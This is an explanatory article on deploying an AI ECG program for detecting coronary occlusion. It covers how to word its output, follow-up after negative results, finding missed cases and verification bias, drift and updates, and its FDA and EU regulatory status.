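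The hospital should also break the results down by the wall of the heart affected, sex, age and any condition that distorts the ECG. The STEMI criteria already use different cut-offs for men and women, and a network trained mostly on men could treat a woman's smaller ST shift as normal. In Sweden, 12% of occlusions were in patients with left bundle branch block, pacing or a thickened ventricle, so a test with 138 occlusions would include about 17 such cases. If the software found 5 of the 17, its sensitivity in this group could be anywhere from 10% to 56%. This estimate is precise enough to support a warning to doctors but not to compare two products. If a subgroup shows no significant difference, it may be too small to reveal one.

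### How to word the output

Research on automation bias suggests that a doctor who sees "normal" may stop looking. The safest general rule is to print positive findings and never to present their absence as reassurance. Queen of Hearts has used the output "Not OMI", which a busy reader could easily take as a diagnosis.

If the software prints nothing, however, the doctor can't distinguish a negative result from a failed analysis. A short neutral line, such as "analysis complete, no alarm", solves this. The hospital also gives up a little information, because a negative result lowers the risk. In Sweden, 1.9% of all patients had an occlusion, compared with 0.9% of those the software didn't flag at its default cut-off. But 0.9% is still too high a risk to stop investigating.

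A hospital might withhold a label such as "lateral infarction" if most of its flags are false and doctors have learned to ignore them. Doctors then lose the true cases among those flags. A reader who sees "inferior infarction" on some printouts may also assume that the software checks for lateral infarction, so the printout should list the sites that the software doesn't assess. A hospital also has good reason not to print labels that had very few test cases, since nobody knows how often they are right.

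Merging the site labels into "possible acute infarction" helps when the software is unsure which wall is affected but fairly sure that one is. The merged label omits the location, which staff use to decide which extra leads to record, though the printout could still name the leads with the abnormal signal. Merging works only if the underlying labels describe acute infarctions. Most PTB-XL infarction labels with a known stage describe older damage, so a network trained on them would print "possible acute infarction" for many patients with old scars.

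The last option is to print the measured sensitivity beside a negative result, for example "No occlusion pattern found. In testing, this software missed 48 of every 100 occlusions." A doctor could misread this as a 48% chance that the patient has an occlusion, when the actual chance was about 1 in 107. Printing the NPV instead would avoid that misunderstanding but cause a worse one, because "99% of patients with this result had no occlusion" sounds like a reason to stop investigating, even though 98% of all patients tested had no occlusion. A long warning on every printout also takes up space, and people will stop reading it.

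None of the experiments described earlier compared different wordings of a negative result, so a hospital has to choose between these options mostly by reasoning. It could test them cheaply by showing its own doctors the same ECGs of missed occlusions with differently worded printouts.

### What should happen after a negative result

The 2025 US guideline on acute coronary syndromes, from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and three other societies, and the European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guideline give similar advice for patients whose first ECG doesn't settle the diagnosis:

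- Repeat the ECG, especially if the pain continues, returns or gets worse.
- Record leads V7 to V9 if a posterior infarction is possible.
- Measure high-sensitivity troponin on arrival and again after one to two hours.
- Perform angiography within two hours if pain continues despite treatment, or if the patient is in shock or has a dangerous heart rhythm.

None of these steps should depend on what the software prints. They also recover fewer missed occlusions than one might hope.

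In the study by Carvalho and colleagues, analysing later ECGs identified only about a fifth of the occlusions that the software had missed at first. At the same rate, later ECGs would identify about 43 of the 224 missed occlusions in Sweden. Powerful Medical's summary of the study calls the software's sensitivity for ruling out an occlusion on the first ECG limited, and gives a specificity of 78%.

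Repeat ECGs also need a human reader because Queen of Hearts doesn't compare a tracing with earlier ones, according to Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*. A rise in a patient's score from 0.10 to 0.45 in 20 minutes is worrying, but both results are negative at a cut-off of 0.5. A hospital can reduce this problem by displaying the two scores and tracings side by side. Each extra ECG also adds another chance of a false alarm. With a specificity of 99% and unrelated errors, taking three ECGs per patient instead of one would raise false alarms from 10 to about 30 per 1,000 patients without an occlusion.

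A fixed rule for posterior leads, such as recording them for every patient with continuing pain and no alarm, would be more reliable than waiting for a doctor to think of posterior infarction. Recording them takes a nurse a few minutes per patient, and most of these patients will have normal posterior leads.

Because troponin is a poor guide to whether the artery is blocked, a raised result shouldn't automatically mean that the patient waits until the next day for an angiogram. Continuing pain is then the main reason for an urgent angiogram, but in DIFOCCULT-3 this and the other high-risk criteria caught very few occlusions. Morphine can also relieve the pain while the artery stays closed. A hospital could require a named doctor to reassess the patient at a set time and call the cardiologist if the pain has continued or needed strong painkillers.

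### Finding the misses after the software goes live

Staff in the catheter laboratory discover a false alarm within an hour or two. A missed occlusion usually appears in the records as an ordinary NSTEMI with an angiogram the next day, and nobody connects it with the software. To find these misses, the hospital has to link every troponin result, angiogram and death back to the patient's first ECG.

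To track missed infarctions, the hospital must store the score of every ECG, including unflagged ones, with the software version and the cut-off in use. This is harder with a smartphone app. If doctors photograph only the ECGs that worry them, the app has no record of the others, and an occlusion on an unphotographed ECG will not count as a miss. The hospital should count it anyway, because the app raised no alarm for that patient.

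The usual quality measure for heart attack care, the time from arrival to the reopening of the artery, won't reveal the misses either. Hospitals normally calculate it for patients treated as emergencies, so the average leaves out a patient with a missed occlusion who waits 19 hours. The same limit would normally apply to the average saving of 48 minutes that Powerful Medical advertises after hospitals adopted its software.

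Verification bias arises when the test result influences who gets the definitive examination. Suppose 100 patients have an occlusion and the software flags 60 of them. While the output is hidden from doctors, 80% of each group have an angiogram. Once doctors see the output, they send 95% of flagged patients for an angiogram but only 50% of the others.

| | Flagged occlusions confirmed | Unflagged occlusions confirmed | Measured sensitivity |
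|---|---|---|---|
| Output hidden | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 60% |
| Output visible | 57 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% |

The software's measured sensitivity has risen by 14 points only because doctors have stopped looking for 12 of the occlusions it misses, so those misses are no longer counted. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the software was working well when it had begun to do harm. An early warning would be a fall in the share of unflagged patients with raised troponin who have an angiogram.

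Statisticians can correct for verification bias by assuming that the verified patients in each group are typical of the rest. That assumption is doubtful here, because doctors also choose patients for angiography by their pain, troponin and general health. Reviewing a random sample avoids the assumption but finds few of the missed occlusions. Among 7,300 patients, the software would miss about 67 occlusions, and a thorough review of a random tenth of the unflagged patients would find only about seven. It is better to review every unflagged patient with raised troponin, and a small random sample of the others as a check.

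### Drift and software updates

Performance can change without any change to the software. For example, the hospital may buy new ECG machines, or ambulance crews may start taking more of the obvious STEMIs straight to the catheter laboratory. A drop in sensitivity is hard to detect from the misses alone. An average Swedish department has about 56 occlusions a year. At a true sensitivity of 52%, the software would find 29 of them on average, with a normal range of about 22 to 36. If the sensitivity fell to 40%, it would find 22 on average, which is still within that range.

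Other signs appear sooner. Such a department would have about five alarms a month, and a month with none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the hospital should check the equipment if it sees one. It can also track the distribution of scores across all ECGs, including unflagged ones. If the median score shifts in the week when new machines arrive, the cause is probably technical. These checks can't measure sensitivity, but the hospital can use them to decide when to investigate.

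Queen of Hearts is a locked algorithm, so it doesn't retrain itself during use. Its maker can still release new versions, and researchers have already tested at least two with different calibration. Makers of medical AI often update their devices. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by a US consultancy, lists 86 authorisations of AI devices in three months. Twelve were Special 510(k)s, a short route for changes to a maker's own device. They changed such things as model outputs, patient populations and clinical integrations. Makers can also use a predetermined change control plan, in which the regulator agrees in advance to certain later changes.

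Before installing an update, a hospital should run both versions on the same stored ECGs, using its existing cut-off. Berger and colleagues recommend this paired comparison for any claim that one model is better than another. Suppose the old version found 120 of 200 stored occlusions and the new one finds 126. That looks like a small improvement, but the new version might have found 14 occlusions that the old one missed and missed 8 that the old one found. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The hospital should review the eight newly missed cases closely, because they may share a feature, such as a posterior infarction, that the totals don't show.

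### What the FDA authorised in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Powerful Medical announced in *Powerful Medical Receives FDA De Novo Approval for PMcardio Queen of Hearts* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted Queen of Hearts De Novo authorisation. The company describes this as the first FDA authorisation of AI software that reads ECGs for acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist. De Novo is the route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent already on the market. The FDA usually attaches "special controls", binding requirements for that type of device, and later products of the same type can then apply through the simpler 510(k) route.

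The intended use is narrower than the advertising suggests. Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* sets these conditions for the United States:

- The patient is at least 22 years old and has symptoms that suggest an acute coronary syndrome.
- A reader has interpreted the first ECG as low or indeterminate risk.
- A negative output doesn't exclude a heart attack or a blocked artery, and staff should not change standard care because of it.
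- A cardiology specialist should review the findings, and nobody should base treatment on the software alone.

These conditions direct the software at the patients in whom it is least sensitive, because a reader would seldom classify an obvious STEMI as low risk, so the warning about negative results is justified. The TITAN OMI trial, which began recruiting in August 2025, is testing real-time use of the software in 500 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome but no typical STEMI. This use is close to the US indication, but 500 patients are too few to measure an effect on deaths.

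The US conditions also conflict with one of the software's main selling points, fewer false activations of the catheter laboratory. Powerful Medical advertises an 81% reduction, along with 92% sensitivity. Both figures match the three-hospital US registry described earlier, which the American College of Cardiology also covers in *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025). Preventing a false activation means calling off the team because the output is negative, and the US conditions advise against changing care for that reason. Doctors were also already concerned about the patients in the registry, unlike patients whose first ECG looks low-risk. The company also claims double the sensitivity of "standard STEMI pathways", but in the registry the software found only 1.3 times as many infarctions as standard triage. Doubling is closer to what studies found when they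 compared the software with the STEMI criteria alone.

The indications page doesn't include the special controls or the test results that the FDA reviewed. A hospital should ask for the FDA's classification order and decision summary, and check in particular how many test patients had a low-risk first ECG.

A second FDA decision in the same week is easy to confuse with this one. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports a final order that took effect on 11 September and put "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" in Class II, with special controls. The order arose from Viz HCM, which looks for a thickened heart muscle, and the classification dates from August 2023. Software in this category suggests that a patient may have a specific condition and needs further tests. The FDA lists software for coronary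 artery disease under the same regulation, but detecting long-term narrowing of the arteries is different from detecting an acute blockage. Queen of Hearts presumably has its own category, since it could have used the 510(k) route if it fitted the existing one.

### Warnings on other ECG software

Other AI programs for ECGs have similar limits. According to the FDA text for Viz HCM, as reproduced by Innolitics, doctors should use the software alongside standard care. They should not use it to rule out hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or in patients with pacemakers. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, reports that Tempus ECG-PH, which the FDA cleared in August 2026 to look for high blood pressure in the lungs, isn't for use as a stand-alone test, for repeated monitoring or on paced rhythms.

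Powerful Medical's general ECG program, Core AI, has vaguer warnings. It covers adults with chest pain and other common heart symptoms, as well as routine check-ups. The European instructions call its output "advice only" and say it should not be the sole means of diagnosis. Unlike the US conditions for Queen of Hearts, they don't specifically warn that a heart attack is still possible after a negative result. Core AI remains investigational in the United States, so a hospital there can't assume that the Queen of Hearts authorisation covers every reading in the same app.

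### What European law requires

In the European Union, Powerful Medical's heart attack detector is a Class IIb medical device, one step below the highest risk class. TÜV SÜD, an independent certification body, has certified it, according to the company's *PMcardio's Certifications*. It is intended for professionals trained in ECG interpretation, who must weigh its output against the patient's symptoms, history and other tests.

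Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker must keep collecting data on the device's performance in use and update a safety report at least once a year. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if a patient has died. Whether a single missed occlusion counts as an incident is debatable, because the maker has never promised that the device will detect every one. The regulation also requires makers to report certain rising trends, but a maker can see a trend in misses only if hospitals look for them and pass on the results.

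The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. It requires hospitals that use such AI to assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Six months of logs would be too little to measure sensitivity, since an average Swedish department sees only about 28 occlusions in that time.
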